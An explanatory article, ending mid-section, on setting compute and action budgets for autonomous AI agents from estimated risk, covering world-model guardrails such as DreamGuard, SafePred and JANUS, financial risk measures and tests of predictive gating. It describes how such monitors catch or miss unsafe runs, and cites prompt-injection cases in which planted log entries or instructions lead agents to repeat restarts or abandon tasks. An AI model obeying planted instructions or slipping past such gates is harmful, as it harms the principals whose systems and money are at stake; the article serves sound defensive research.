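# Setting compute and action budgets for autonomous AI agents from estimated risk

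## What it means to budget an agent's thinking and acting by risk

An autonomous AI agent is a software system that pursues a goal on someone's behalf and works out its own steps. It reads information, decides what to do, calls tools such as a database or an email service, and uses the results to decide what to do next. Most current agents are built around a large language model. When no person approves each step, someone has to decide in advance how much computation the agent may use, which takes time and money, and how much harm its actions may risk. Risk-based budgeting sets both limits from predictions of what could go wrong. The agent then spends more computation on risky decisions, and risky actions use up more of its allowance for potential harm. This approach draws on decision theory, planning under uncertainty, insurance mathematics and bank regulation, and most of the experiments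 with language-model agents date from 2025 and 2026.

### The agent and its two budgets

Foster (2026), in *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science*, describes an agent as having a goal, a memory that lasts from one interaction to the next, an interface to its surroundings, and a generator of courses of action. The generator separates an agent from ordinary automation. An engineer can inspect a conventional program's steps before it runs because a developer has already written them, but an agent composes its steps as it works, so nobody can review them in advance. Foster also distinguishes ability from authority. An agent may be able to delete a database without being authorised to do so for every goal. Authority comes from the principal, the person or organisation on whose behalf the agent acts and whose losses are at stake.

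Most agents have several subsystems, meaning parts that use their own resources. *AI Agent Systems* (Xu, 2026) lists the language model that makes the decisions, a memory, planners, routers that pick tools, critics that check a proposal before it takes effect, and world models. A sub-agent that takes on part of a task for the main agent also counts as a subsystem.

The world model matters most for risk. *Agentic World Modeling* (Chu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) defines it by its function, which is to predict the next state from the current state and an action. The agent selects actions, and the world model predicts their effects. Some world models predict only one step, while others chain predictions to simulate a whole plan. For a change to customer records, a one-step model predicts the new contents of the table, and a simulator also predicts the wrong invoices that a bad table would produce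 next week.

*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports that researchers disagree about whether language models contain world models. A designer can set budgets without settling this by adding a separate predictor. In *Towards a Belief-Based World Model for LLM Agents* (2026), the language model reasons and selects actions while another module estimates present and future states. The present state has to be estimated too, because predictions that start from a wrong assumption can be wrong. For example, a simulator that wrongly assumes a car's blind spot is empty will predict a safe lane change however many times it runs, and the error can only be corrected by checking the blind spot.

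The compute budget is the tokens (the word fragments a language model reads and writes), time or money that a subsystem may spend on thinking, simulating and checking. The action budget is the total exposure an agent may create in a period by acting on the outside world. Exposure is the loss that could remain after the principal has undone everything it can. Mohammadi and Bindschaedler (2026) justify this measure in *The Irreversibility Budget* by noting that a cancelled draft order, a completed order and a signed long-term contract leave very different losses.

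Other writers divide the budgets further. *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (2026), on agents that run computer networks, budgets tool calls, tokens, time, and the risk of committing a change that breaks a rule. Bhati (2026), in *Beyond Code Generation*, treats an agent's autonomy as a privilege with three budgets: money and computation, risk, and human attention. Human attention is easy to forget, but it is also scarce when a reviewer must approve forty actions an hour.

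### How a budget differs from a permission

A budget limits how much an agent can spend in total, whereas a permission is a fixed rule that applies to the hundredth request just as it did to the first. *Insuring Every Action* (Chen, 2026) draws this contrast for agents that alter databases and issue refunds, and proposes replacing the fixed rule with a reserve that shrinks as the agent acts.

*RATION* (Du, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2026) shows that an agent can do harm without exceeding its permissions. For example, an attacker could plant a false log entry that leads an agent to restart a service it is allowed to restart. One restart is harmless, but repeated restarts prevent customers from using the service. The system therefore supports limits on a single action, such as $200 per transfer, and on a total, such as three emails per task. The paper traces risk-based access control to a 2004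 report by JASON, a group of scientists who advise the US government. The approach saw little use in the following two decades, perhaps because ordinary permissions worked well enough for human users. People act at a limited rate and have reason to fear the consequences, but neither restraint applies to software agents.

A running total can still miss harm that comes from a combination of actions. *DreamGuard* (Lin, Yu and colleagues, 2026), which uses a world model to score an action's risk before it runs, describes an agent that finds an internal file, moves it to a shared folder and later creates a public link. Each action carries little risk on its own, so adding up the three risks would miss the harm. The budget catches such a sequence only if the estimate for the third action takes account of the first two.

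Agent budgets also differ from operating system resource limits. An operating system kills a process that exceeds its memory limit, and the process never reasons about that limit. Foster argues that an agent should weigh its budget against the value of its goal, use more of it when more is at stake, and simplify its approach as the budget runs low. Enforcement has to come before the agent acts, because stopping an agent after it has sent a payment doesn't recover the money.

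### The loop, with a worked example

In this made-up example, a shop's back-office agent can issue refunds, change the customer database and email customers. The agent proposes a database change that is worth $500 if it works. The world model estimates a 2% probability of failure, and a failure would cost $40,000 even after the shop has restored what it can. A $5 check, such as a trial run on a copy of the data, catches 90% of failures, and the agent cancels the change when the check catches one. The decision takes six steps.

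1. Predict. The world model forecasts what the change will do to the records and to whatever depends on them.
2. Estimate the risk. The forecast becomes a risk estimate, a probability or distribution of loss: here, a 2% chance of losing $40,000.
3. Divide the budgets. An allocator, the procedure that turns risk estimates into budgets, grants $5 of computation for the check and decides how much of the day's exposure may go to database work, leaving the rest for refunds and emails.
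4. Gate the action. The gate lets the change run, passes it to a human, or replaces it with a safe default, a less committing action that the designer fixed beforehand. For a database change, the agent might write out the proposed edits without applying them.
5. Charge for it. The system deducts an amount from the action budget.
6. Compare with the outcome. The shop records whether the change failed and uses the record to correct later estimates.

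The example also shows why the two budgets should be set together. Spending $5 on computation for the check makes the change worth making and cuts the expected loss charged to the action budget by nine-tenths. Without the check, the change brings in $490 on average (98% of $500) and loses $800 on average, so the shop does better to leave the database alone. The check cuts the chance of an uncaught failure from 2% to 0.2% and the average loss to $80. If it never stops a sound change, the average gain is $490 less $80 less $5, or $405.

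Real agents may gain less than this from prediction. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer*, gave seven language models forecasts of their actions' consequences in two test environments. Heavier use of prediction did not consistently improve safety, and it could reduce the share of tasks completed while substantially raising the cost. Some safety gains remained even when the predictions were corrupt, so the content of the forecasts cannot have produced those gains. The weakness lies between the second and fourth steps, because a language model that receives a warning does not reliably act on it. Chen, Du and colleagues do the final comparison of risk with budget in code outside the language model, as do Mohammadi and Bindschaedler. This prevents the model from deciding whether an action passes the check, but it does not correct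 a bad forecast.

### Three measures of one loss

Setting a budget requires expressing each risk as a single number, and there are several ways to do this. One is expected loss, the average loss across all possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. For the unchecked change, it is 2% of $40,000, or $800.

Value at risk is the amount that losses will stay at or below with a stated probability, such as 95%. The database change causes no loss in 98% of cases, so its 95% value at risk is zero.

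Expected shortfall, also called CVaR, is the average loss across a specified worst share of cases, such as the worst 5%. If 2% of cases are failures that each lose $40,000 and the rest lose nothing, the worst 5% includes all the failures plus another 3% of cases with no loss. The expected shortfall is then (2% × $40,000 + 3% × $0) ÷ 5%, or $16,000.

Acerbi and Tasche (2001), in *Expected Shortfall*, explain the difference between the last two measures in terms of the worst cases. Value at risk is the smallest loss in those cases, and expected shortfall is the average loss. They also warn against calculating expected shortfall with a shortcut, which is to average every outcome at or beyond the value at risk. The shortcut is correct for smooth distributions but can be badly wrong for an all-or-nothing loss. In the shop's case, the value at risk is zero, so the shortcut averages every outcome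 and gives $800 instead of the correct $16,000.

For comparison, suppose the agent pays a customer an $800 goodwill refund, which the shop will certainly not recover. The table leaves out the $5 cost of the check.

| Measure | Database change, unchecked | Database change, checked | $800 refund |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected loss | $800 | $80 | $800 |
| 95% value at risk | $0 | $0 | $800 |
| 95% expected shortfall | $16,000 | $1,600 | $800 |

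The refund and the unchecked change have the same expected loss. The refund has the higher value at risk, but few shopkeepers would accept that it is the more dangerous of the two. The unchecked change has an expected shortfall twenty times that of the refund.

If the agent has an action budget of $20,000 a day, the number of changes it can make depends on which of these measures is used to charge for each one, even though the world model's prediction stays the same. Under expected loss, the agent can make 25 unchecked changes. The chance that at least one of the 25 fails is about 40% if failures are independent, and a single failure costs twice the day's budget. Under value at risk, changes use none of the budget, so the agent can make any number of them. Under expected shortfall, it can make one unchecked change or twelve checked ones.

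None of the three caps what the shop can lose. Even the one change that expected shortfall allows could cost $40,000. To guarantee that losses stay below $20,000, the system would have to charge the full $40,000 for the change, and then the agent could never make it. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) applies a distinction from banking to this problem. An organisation can budget for expected harm as a running cost, just as a bank sets aside provisions for bad loans. Unexpected harm lies further out in the distribution. A bank would hold capital against it, but the operator of an agent must rely on containing the damage. Irreversible harm has no buffer, so the only protection is to prevent it.

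Agents tend to have the kind of losses that averages hide. Pan, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-risk-aware Agent Safety*, observe that most of an agent's actions cause almost no loss, but a small fraction can cause large ones, so the mean stays low even when the worst cases are severe. Their system weights the worst outcomes most heavily and compares the result with a budget that earlier risky steps have reduced. Value at risk hides such losses even more thoroughly. Acerbi, Nordio and Sirtori (2001), in *Expected Shortfall as a Tool for Financial Risk Management*, give the example of investors who sell protection against disasters, and who nearly always earn a little but occasionally lose a fortune. If the probability of disaster is below 5%, their 95% value at risk is negative, as if they ran no risk. Similarly, the value at risk of the back-office agent's unchecked change is minus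 $500, because the $500 gain counts as a negative loss.

Value at risk can also rise when risks are pooled. Two independent database changes have a 4.0% chance of at least one failure, which is still inside the 5% that the measure ignores. A third change raises the chance to 5.9%, and the value at risk of the batch jumps from zero to $40,000, although each change on its own scores zero. Acerbi and colleagues give an example of two bonds that never default together, where each bond has a value at risk of 8.9 and the pair has 27.8. This is a problem when a limit is divided among several parties, such as the branches of a bank in Acerbi and Tasche's example, because every party can stay within its share while the total exceeds the limit. The expected shortfall of a pool never exceeds the sum of its parts' expected shortfalls. This property, called subadditivity, is one of four that Artzner,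 Delbaen and colleagues require of a sound measure in *Coherent Measures of Risk* (1999).

*Subadditivity re–examined*, a discussion paper from the Financial Markets Group, uses theory and simulations to argue that value at risk is subadditive in most practical applications, and that coherence alone is no reason to choose a more complicated measure. That may well hold for a trading desk's portfolios, but it does not hold for the shop, whose losses are rare, large and all-or-nothing. The Basel Committee, which sets international standards for bank supervisors, replaced value at risk with expected shortfall in its 2016 revision of the market-risk rules to capture losses in the tail. The current text, which the Bank for International Settlements (BIS) publishes, sets the level at 97.5%. At that level the unchecked database change has an expected shortfall of $32,000, double the 95% figure, so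 the principal has to choose the level as well as the measure.

### Calibration and discrimination

All of these figures depend on the 2% estimate. A forecaster can get such probabilities wrong through poor calibration or poor discrimination, which need different fixes. A forecaster is well calibrated if its stated probabilities match observed frequencies, so that about 2% of the changes it rates at 2% fail. It discriminates well if it gives risky cases higher scores than safe ones.

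Suppose the shop has a log of 1,000 past changes, 20 of which failed. Forecaster A gave every change a 2% chance of failing. These forecasts are perfectly calibrated, but they don't distinguish the changes that failed from those that succeeded. If the shop charges each change its expected loss under A's forecasts, the charges add up to $800,000, exactly what the 20 failures cost. But because the forecasts are all the same, they can't help the shop decide where to spend computation, so it must check all 1,000 changes, for $5,000, or none of them.

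Forecaster B gave a 60% chance of failure to each of the 20 changes that failed and 20% to each of the 980 that worked. B's discrimination is perfect, so the shop could send just those 20 changes to the check for $100. But because B's calibration is very poor, each change that would work is charged $8,000 in expected loss. The $20,000 budget covers only two of them, and the agent is then idle for the rest of the day.

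B's estimates are easier to correct than A's. The shop can use the log to read B's 60% as near certainty and B's 20% as close to zero. Relabelling doesn't help with A's estimates, because A gave the same number to the changes that failed and the changes that worked. A needs new information about each change to tell them apart.

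## How a world model estimates the risk of an action

The shop's budget started from a 2% chance that a database change would fail. A world model has to estimate such a probability from the agent's history and proposed action. The calculation usually has four stages: encode the history, predict the state the action would lead to, score that state for harm, and combine that score with scores for earlier steps or longer horizons. Lin and colleagues built the DreamGuard guardrail around these stages.

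### From a proposed action to a score

Before each tool call, DreamGuard receives the task instruction, the latest observation and the proposed action. A small language model converts each into a list of 2,560 numbers, without generating text. The world model merges these lists into a latent state, a compact numerical summary of the run so far. One part of the state is a list of 1,024 numbers that the model updates at every step. The other part is a set of 32 random variables, each with 32 possible values, which represent what remains uncertain. The state stays the same size however long the run gets, so a check at step 300 takes no more compute than a check at step 3.

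The model estimates risk before the agent acts, so it can't use the observation that would follow. It updates its summary with the proposed action and predicts the random part of the next state from that summary alone. Two small networks then score the predicted state, one for immediate hazard (the action itself would cause harm) and the other for accumulating risk (the run is heading towards harm). When an agent moves an internal file to a shared folder, the hazard score should stay low and the accumulating-risk score should start to rise.

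Lin and colleagues first train the world model to predict the next observation as a list of numbers rather than text. They then train the two scores on runs in which they know which step, if any, was the first hazardous one. The immediate-hazard score has a target of 1 at that step and 0 elsewhere. The accumulating-risk score also has a target of 1 at the hazardous step, but it has positive targets for the three steps before it too. The target *d* steps before the hazard is exp(−(*d* − 1)/1.5), which gives 1.00, 0.51 and 0.26 for one, two and three steps. Earlier steps and all steps of a safe run have a target of 0.

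Early signs of trouble are weak and noisy, so DreamGuard smooths the accumulating-risk score in two ways. A running average lets old scores fade gradually, which picks up weak evidence that persists. A plain average of the last few scores picks up a sudden rise. A formula called noisy-or fuses both averages with the immediate-hazard score:

S = 1 − (1 − *w*₁*h*)(1 − *w*₂*a*)(1 − *w*₃*m*)

Here *h* is the immediate-hazard score, *a* is the running average, *m* is the recent average, and the *w*s are weights the developers chose using held-out runs. With all weights at 1 and scores of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.3, the fused score is 1 − 0.9 × 0.7 × 0.7, or 0.56. One strong signal can push the fused score close to 1, and several weak signals together raise it more than each would alone.

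The gate blocks the action if the immediate-hazard score reaches one threshold, and holds it for a more cautious response if the fused score reaches another. Otherwise it allows the action. Lin and colleagues set both thresholds using the scores of safe runs, so that only a chosen share of safe runs should trigger an alert.

### How well DreamGuard works

Lin and colleagues trained DreamGuard on SafetyDrift, a benchmark of runs in which risk builds up over several steps. It intervened in 96.3% of the unsafe held-out runs and 3.7% of the safe ones. They then tested it with the same thresholds on three benchmarks that mostly contain immediate hazards, such as prompt injection, where an attacker hides instructions in material the agent reads. On these benchmarks, it caught between 74% and 77% of unsafe runs and interrupted between 10% and 29% of safe ones. Each check took 25 milliseconds on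 average.

A live test used 100 cases with simulated tools and an agent running on GPT-5.1. DreamGuard raised the safety rate on the 48 unsafe cases from 18.75% (9 cases) to 72.92% (35 cases), while the agent's completion rate on the 52 harmless tasks fell from 94.23% (49 tasks) to 90.38% (47 tasks). With TS-Guard, a model that mainly judges the current action, the agent also completed 47 harmless tasks, and 32 unsafe cases were stopped. The test is therefore weak evidence that prediction caused DreamGuard's improvement in safety.

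Removing parts of the system gives better evidence. On ASSE-Security, one of the three other benchmarks, the full version interrupted 9.8% of safe runs. A version that scored the current state instead of the predicted one interrupted 25.4% of safe runs and caught slightly fewer unsafe ones. A version without the recurrent state caught every unsafe run but interrupted 73.7% of safe ones.

DreamGuard's early warnings are less dependable than its detection. It intervened before the first hazardous step in 96.3% of unsafe SafetyDrift runs but in only 34.8% of unsafe ASSE-Security runs. Even on SafetyDrift, it gives no useful warning in one of the developers' own examples. The agent in that example has to replace a software package that has a known vulnerability, and the benchmark marks its eighth action as the hazard. The third column below applies the training formula to this run.

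| Step | Proposed action | Training target for accumulating risk | Fused score | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Read the list of packages | 0 | 0.075 | Pass |
| 2 | Read the vulnerability report | 0 | 0.341 | Pass |
| 3 | Read the deployment settings | 0 | 0.299 | Pass |
| 4 | List the Python files | 0 | 0.203 | Pass |
| 5 | Look for setup files | 0.26 | 0.049 | Pass |
| 6 | Search for uses of the package | 0.51 | 0.005 | Pass |
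| 7 | Look up available versions | 1.00 | 0.007 | Pass |
| 8 | Contact the public package index | 1.00 | 0.921 | Hold |

The score falls to almost zero when it should rise. The gate still works, because it only has to stop the action in time, and it does. But an allocator meant to add compute as danger approached, based on this score, would have added it at steps 2 and 3 and removed it by step 6.

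### Forecasts written in words

*SafePred* (Chen, Liao and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model as the world model for agents that operate a computer through its screen, so people can read its predictions, unlike DreamGuard's predicted state. The model receives the screen contents, the task, the plan, recent steps, a set of safety policies and the proposed action. It writes a short-term forecast of how the screen will change and a long-term forecast of how the action will affect the task, such as by creating an obstacle that the agent can't reverse. In the paper's main example, an agent changes a computer's system-wide version of Python to get one project running, which breaks other software that needs the old version. SafePred doesn't simulate the steps in between, because errors build up when a model chains predictions of a changing screen.

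The model then lists the policies that the predicted outcome would violate, and a fixed rule turns the list into a score. If the score exceeds a threshold, the agent receives the model's explanation and proposes a different action. This feedback is the main advantage of a forecast in words. On OS-Harm, a benchmark for computer-using agents, the share of tasks that complied with the policies rose from 87% to 99%, and task success rose from 22% to 35%. On WASP, which tests prompt injection on websites, compliance rose from 54.8% to 97.6%.

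The evidence that SafePred predicts delayed harm is weaker. Chen and colleagues selected 44 OS-Harm tasks with long-term risks, and the unprotected agent already complied in 93.2% of them. SafePred raised this to 100%, a difference of three tasks.

SafePred also raised average token use on OS-Harm from about 133,000 to 248,000 and roughly tripled average latency. A smaller model that Chen and colleagues trained for the job used somewhat fewer tokens, but compliance dropped to 94% and task success to 23%. They also report that SafePred sometimes mistakes planted instructions for ordinary warnings, and that vague policies lead to poor risk assessments. When Lin and colleagues tested SafePred in their own live setup, it reached a safety rate of only 41.67% and took between 7 and 19 seconds per check on their benchmarks. That setup used tool calls, so it may not have suited a system built for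 screens, but the result suggests that the high compliance figures don't carry over to every agent.

An accurate forecast can still omit information needed to judge safety. *JANUS* (Xiong, Hao and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by training the forecast and the judgement together. Its guard model, Vanguard, writes a short summary of what the agent will probably do next and what will result. It then reads the summary alongside the history and labels the run safe, unsafe or potentially unsafe. In training, half the reward for a summary is for matching what happened next, and half is for leading to correct labels.

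Across four benchmarks, attacks or unsafe behaviour succeeded in 7.1% of cases with Vanguard, compared with 39.7% without a guard and an average of 23.0% with six other defences. Xiong and colleagues tested how much the forecast contributes on three of the benchmarks. Attacks succeeded in 7.2% of cases with the full system, 12.3% when the model judged without writing a summary of what would happen next, and 25.4% when the two tasks were trained separately. Giving the full system a summary of what really happened next lowered the rate only from 7.2% to 5.2%, so a perfect forecast would not prevent most of the remaining failures. Zhao and colleagues also observed safety violations after predictions that they had verified.

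Vanguard has to generate text twice at every step, and it works less well early in a run. On LPS-Bench, which tests long plans by computer-using agents, 49.8% of attacks succeeded when Vanguard had only the first quarter of the run, compared with 7.5% when it had the whole run. Its labels also suit a gate better than a budget. In the experiments, actions labelled potentially unsafe still ran, but a budget should deduct something for them. To decide how much to deduct, the shop would first have to record how often actions with each label caused harm.

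### Why a score from 0 to 1 is not a probability

Multiplying DreamGuard's score by the size of the possible loss gives an expected loss only if the score is calibrated, and neither the training nor the fusion formula ensures that it is.

One reason is that the training targets mix how likely a hazard is with how soon it will come. If an action always leads to a hazard three steps later, its probability of ending in harm is 100%, but a perfectly trained accumulating-risk score would be 0.26, the target the formula assigns.

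Noisy-or gives a correct probability when the signals represent independent causes of harm. DreamGuard's running average and recent average both come from the same accumulating-risk scores, so fusing them adds another distortion by partly counting the same evidence twice. In the earlier calculation, dropping one of the two averages would have reduced the result from 0.56 to 0.37. The double counting doesn't affect a gate whose threshold is set from the fused scores, but it would mislead someone who reads 0.56 as a 56% chance of harm.

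SafePred's risk score measures something different, which Chen and colleagues describe as the severity of the predicted risk. In one published output, the agent is about to obey a planted instruction to abandon its task. In the forecast, the task is certain to fail, yet the risk score is 0.8.

The share of alerts that are correct also depends on how many runs are unsafe. On ASSE-Security, DreamGuard intervened in 77.2% of unsafe runs and 9.8% of safe ones. At those rates, about 89% of its alerts are correct if half of all runs are unsafe, but only about 14% are correct if 2% are unsafe, as with the shop's database changes.

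These errors would quickly use up a budget. Suppose the shop charged each step of the run in the table its fused score times a possible loss of $40,000. Reading the vulnerability report would cost $13,640, and the $20,000 daily budget would run out at the third step, when the agent had only read files. The total is too high partly because successive scores refer to the same possible hazard, and adding them charges for it repeatedly.

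Calibrating each step wouldn't fully solve this, because multiplying the estimates assumes the steps are independent. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of two steps that both succeed if a single coin lands heads. Each step has a 50% chance of success, so multiplying gives a 25% chance that both succeed, but the true chance is 50%. If one step needs heads and the other needs tails, the product is still 25%, but the true chance is zero.

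### Uncertain outcomes and uncertain models

Even a calibrated risk estimate of 2% can hide an important difference between two kinds of uncertainty, which researchers call aleatoric and epistemic (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2019, *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*). Aleatoric uncertainty remains however good the model is, because the available information doesn't determine what will happen. Epistemic uncertainty arises because the model may not have learned the right probability.

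Suppose the shop trains five world models separately and uses each to estimate the chance that a proposed change will fail. For one change, all five estimates are 2%. For another, four are 0% and the fifth is 10%. The average is 2% in both cases, but the estimates differ only for the second change.

A standard formula separates the two kinds of uncertainty by using entropy, a measure of how unpredictable an outcome is:

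entropy of the average prediction = average entropy of the predictions + disagreement

For a failure probability *p*, the entropy in bits is −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*). The five models' average prediction of 2% has an entropy of 0.141 bits. If all five predict 2%, their average entropy is also 0.141 bits, so the disagreement is zero. If four predict 0% and one predicts 10%, their average entropy is 0.094 bits, and the remaining 0.047 bits, a third of the total, is disagreement.

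More data can shrink that third, because records of similar changes would show whether the fifth model's estimate is correct. For the change that all five models put at 2%, another 10,000 records would only confirm the estimate, if that estimate is right. *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026) similarly states that a perfectly calibrated language model's epistemic uncertainty is the part of its prediction error that a better model could remove, and that the rest is irreducible.

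Computation helps in fewer cases. Running one world model a thousand times measures that model's estimate more precisely but doesn't correct it, whereas consulting a different model or retrieving a missing fact can improve the estimate itself. The shop's $5 trial run produces a new observation, so it can catch a bad change even when all five models give an estimate of 2%. Uncertainty that is irreducible for a model with one set of inputs may disappear when the agent obtains another set. *Towards a Belief-Based World Model for LLM Agents* uses the term "epistemic actions" for steps meant to find something out rather than to advance the task. Lin, Lan and colleagues point out that an agent can query an unreliable tool again, which blurs the line between reducible and irreducible uncertainty. *Position* (2025), a paper on uncertainty in language-model agents, argues that this division is too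 coarse for systems that can ask questions and gather information as they work.

### Measuring disagreement among models

In *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025) show why a safety system should measure disagreement. They trained a world model of a simulated car on data in which the car never entered a certain dangerous area. The model predicted that the car would jump to a safe place if it drove into that area, so a score based on the predicted state would have rated the manoeuvre safe.

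They address this with an ensemble, a set of predictors that start training from different random settings. Each predicts the next state and how much that state could vary. To measure how much the predictors disagree, the system subtracts their average uncertainty from the uncertainty of their combined prediction, as in the five-model example. It treats large disagreement as a danger in itself.

The method was tested on a simulated robot arm that had to pull the middle block out of a stack of three without toppling it. The robot failed in 41% of trials without a safety filter, 30% with a filter that ignored disagreement and 20% with one that used it. A version that didn't separate outcome noise from disagreement was too cautious because it counted ordinary variation in outcomes as a lack of knowledge. It had slightly fewer failures, 18%, but the robot ran out of time in 28% of trials instead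 of 8%.

*World Models* (2026), a survey, describes two methods that respond in opposite ways to disagreement among an agent's models. MOPO penalises plans in proportion to the disagreement, while Plan2Explore rewards the agent for visiting places where its models disagree, because it will learn most there. A budgeting system can use both responses: it can deduct more from the action budget for an action that its models disagree about, and use more computation to find out which model is right.

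Disagreement between models is least reliable far from the training data, where it matters most. Vakalis (2026), in *The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models*, found that it ranked prediction errors well near the training data but poorly further away. Several models can be wrong in the same way about something none of them has encountered. *Lucid Dreaming for World Models* (2026) reports a related fault in uncertainty estimates derived from a model's own predictions, which stay low in unfamiliar situations. The paper's method instead trains the world model to estimate the uncertainty of each predicted state, and this uncertainty grows as the model predicts further ahead.

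An additional problem with language models is that an operator usually runs only one trained model, so there are no other models' predictions to compare with its own. Lin, Lan and colleagues note that the entropy formula then gives a disagreement of zero, so uncertainty from missing knowledge is counted as chance. Querying several agents doesn't necessarily help, because they may share training data and therefore make the same mistakes.

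### What an allocator needs besides a risk score

The most obvious omission from DreamGuard's score is the size of the loss. DreamGuard scored the request to a public package index at 0.921 and, in another published example, scored a call that would have infected the firmware of a company's servers at 0.988. The scores are close because both actions count as hazards, but the losses could differ by several orders of magnitude. An allocator therefore needs a predicted loss, in money or another common unit, as well as the probability.

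The world model must also estimate how much of that loss the principal could undo. Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, sort tool calls into five classes, from R0 for calls that only read data to R4 for those whose effects can't be undone, such as sending information to outsiders. They set three conditions for restoring the earlier state exactly: someone recorded it in full, the principal can restore it without another person's help, and no outsider has seen, received or acted on the changed state. A backup of the shop's customer table satisfies only the first condition. If customers have already paid invoices generated from the faulty table, restoring the table leaves part of the damage in place. It could also erase orders that arrived after the backup.

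Waghmare and Sufi keep reversibility separate from severity because an action may do serious harm even if the principal can later compensate for it. Their reversibility classes are hard to apply consistently. When Sufi reviewed 148 of their draft labels with an AI assistant's help, only 75 matched, and most of the differences were towards less reversible classes. Some disagreements were about whether to assume that outsiders had seen a change.

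A finer scale, such as the 0-to-1 reversibility score in *POLAR* (2026), would make exposure easier to calculate. An action with an exact inverse can score 1, and an irreversible action scores 0. An action that the agent can only compensate for scores lower the more is lost. If cancelling a $1,000 order means forfeiting a 20% deposit, the order scores 0.8 at best, and the exposure is the $200 deposit.

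For its database change, the shop's allocator might receive an estimate that a failure would cost $50,000, of which the shop could recover $10,000, leaving an exposure of $40,000. It would also receive the average failure probability across the five models, 2%, and the range of their predictions. If all five predict 2%, the expected loss is $800 under every model. If four predict 0% and one predicts 10%, the expected loss is zero under four models and $4,000 under the fifth, so the shop has a reason to find out which prediction is right before it lets the change run.

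## How accurate agents' risk estimates are

An allocator that receives a failure probability of 2% and an exposure of $40,000 will set budgets from those numbers even if they are wrong. Two groups published detailed tests of such estimates in 2026. Zhao and colleagues studied forecasts of whether an agent's actions would break safety rules. Kaddour, Patel and colleagues asked coding agents how likely they were to complete a task (*Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*).

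### Three ways to use a forecast

Zhao and colleagues ran GPT-5.6-Terra, GLM-5.3-Flash, Gemini-3.7-Flash and Qwen3.5-27B as agents. In the main comparison, each model also served as its own world model. They tested each agent without a predictor, with a predictor it could consult or ignore, and with a gate like SafePred's that sent risky proposals back with an explanation.

The agents worked in two test environments. HarnessAudit contains digital office tasks with rules about tools, files and information flow, and scores safety from 0 to 100. IS-Bench contains household tasks in a simulator. The IS-Bench figures below are the share of runs in which the agent finished the task and passed the safety checks.

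| Acting model | HarnessAudit safety, no predictor | Optional | Gate | IS-Bench safe success, no predictor | Optional | Gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76.8 | 73.4 | 85.1 | 23.0% | 24.2% | 22.4% |
| Gemini-3.7-Flash | 69.5 | 70.1 | 72.2 | 20.4% | 20.0% | 33.0% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 64.4 | 62.5 | 74.5 | 28.3% | 28.9% | 21.2% |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 72.5 | 75.1 | 78.3 | 27.5% | 22.0% | 26.0% |

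The gate raised all four HarnessAudit safety scores, but on IS-Bench it helped only Gemini. It also lowered HarnessAudit completion scores for two of the models, from 85.7 to 77.3 for GLM and from 89.8 to 85.2 for GPT.

Some of these differences are probably noise. GPT-5.6-Terra never used the optional predictor on IS-Bench, yet its safe successes fell by 5.5 points. Forecasts can't have caused the drop, so it was either chance or a side effect of offering the tool. Zhao and colleagues report three baselines for Qwen without a predictor on HarnessAudit, ranging from 76.8 to 78.8. Gemini's 2.7-point gain with the gate is therefore weak evidence that the gate helps, while the gains of 8 points for Qwen and 10 for GLM are harder to attribute to noise.

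Optional prediction did little because the agents rarely turned a warning into a safer action. They consulted the predictor in 25% to 47% of HarnessAudit runs. After a consultation, they changed their next proposal about nine times in ten, but only 0% to 20% of unsafe proposals became safe. In one run, an agent recognised that filing a compliance report was irreversible and asked for a forecast first. It received a risk score of zero, took the score as approval and filed the report, and the benchmark recorded a breach of an access rule.

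Checking every action greatly increases token use. On HarnessAudit, average use per task rose from about 135,000 tokens without a predictor to 288,000 with the optional one and 850,000 with the gate, 6.3 times the original figure. On IS-Bench, the gate used 3.2 times as many tokens as no predictor. The forecasts themselves account for only part of the increase. The predictor also has to reread the history and the rules at each check, and the agent has to replan after each block. The increase also depends on the setting, and SafePred's developers measured less than a doubling on OS-Harm.

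### Risks further ahead

To test the forecasts separately from the agents' behaviour, Zhao and colleagues gave seven models the start of a recorded run and a proposed action. These were the four models used as agents, plus Qwen3.5-Plus, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Qwen-AgentWorld, which its developers built to simulate agents' environments. The models judged whether the proposed action, or a particular later one, would break a rule. The latest action they judged was the sixth on HarnessAudit and the third on IS-Bench, counting the proposed action as the first.

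Accuracy often held fairly steady as the target action moved further ahead, but recall, the share of risky actions that a predictor flags, fell sharply for several models after the first action. Accuracy can stay high while recall falls because most actions are harmless. In the shop's log of 1,000 database changes with 20 failures, a predictor that calls every change safe is 98% accurate and has a recall of zero. However, Qwen-AgentWorld's recall stayed comparatively stable when the model judged the later action directly, and some of the IS-Bench results recovered at the third action.

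The scoring is stricter than setting a budget requires. Each label applies to one exact action, so if a model predicts a leak at the fourth action and it happens at the third, the error counts as both a miss and a false alarm. Setting an action budget mostly requires estimating the chance that a leak happens at some point in the plan. Zhao and colleagues did not test this easier task, so their results may understate how well the models would do at it.

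### What happens when the forecast is wrong on purpose

Zhao and colleagues then altered the forecasts that the gate used. In four versions, they kept the original judgement (risky or safe) but deleted the explanation, scrambled its key words, or replaced it with an unrelated sentence or filler of similar length. In a fifth, they reversed the judgement. They also replaced the forecast with the real result of running the action in a sandbox, an isolated copy of the environment.

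| What the gate received | Qwen: safety / completion | GLM: safety / completion | Gemini: safety / completion |
|---|---|---|---|
| No predictor or gate | 76.8 / 83.6 | 64.4 / 85.7 | 69.5 / 88.1 |
| Normal forecast | 85.1 / 82.4 | 74.5 / 77.3 | 72.2 / 88.2 |
| Reversed forecast | 90.1 / 13.7 | 87.4 / 19.8 | 100.0 / 4.7 |
| Sandbox result | 84.7 / 78.3 | 73.8 / 78.6 | 82.4 / 89.7 |

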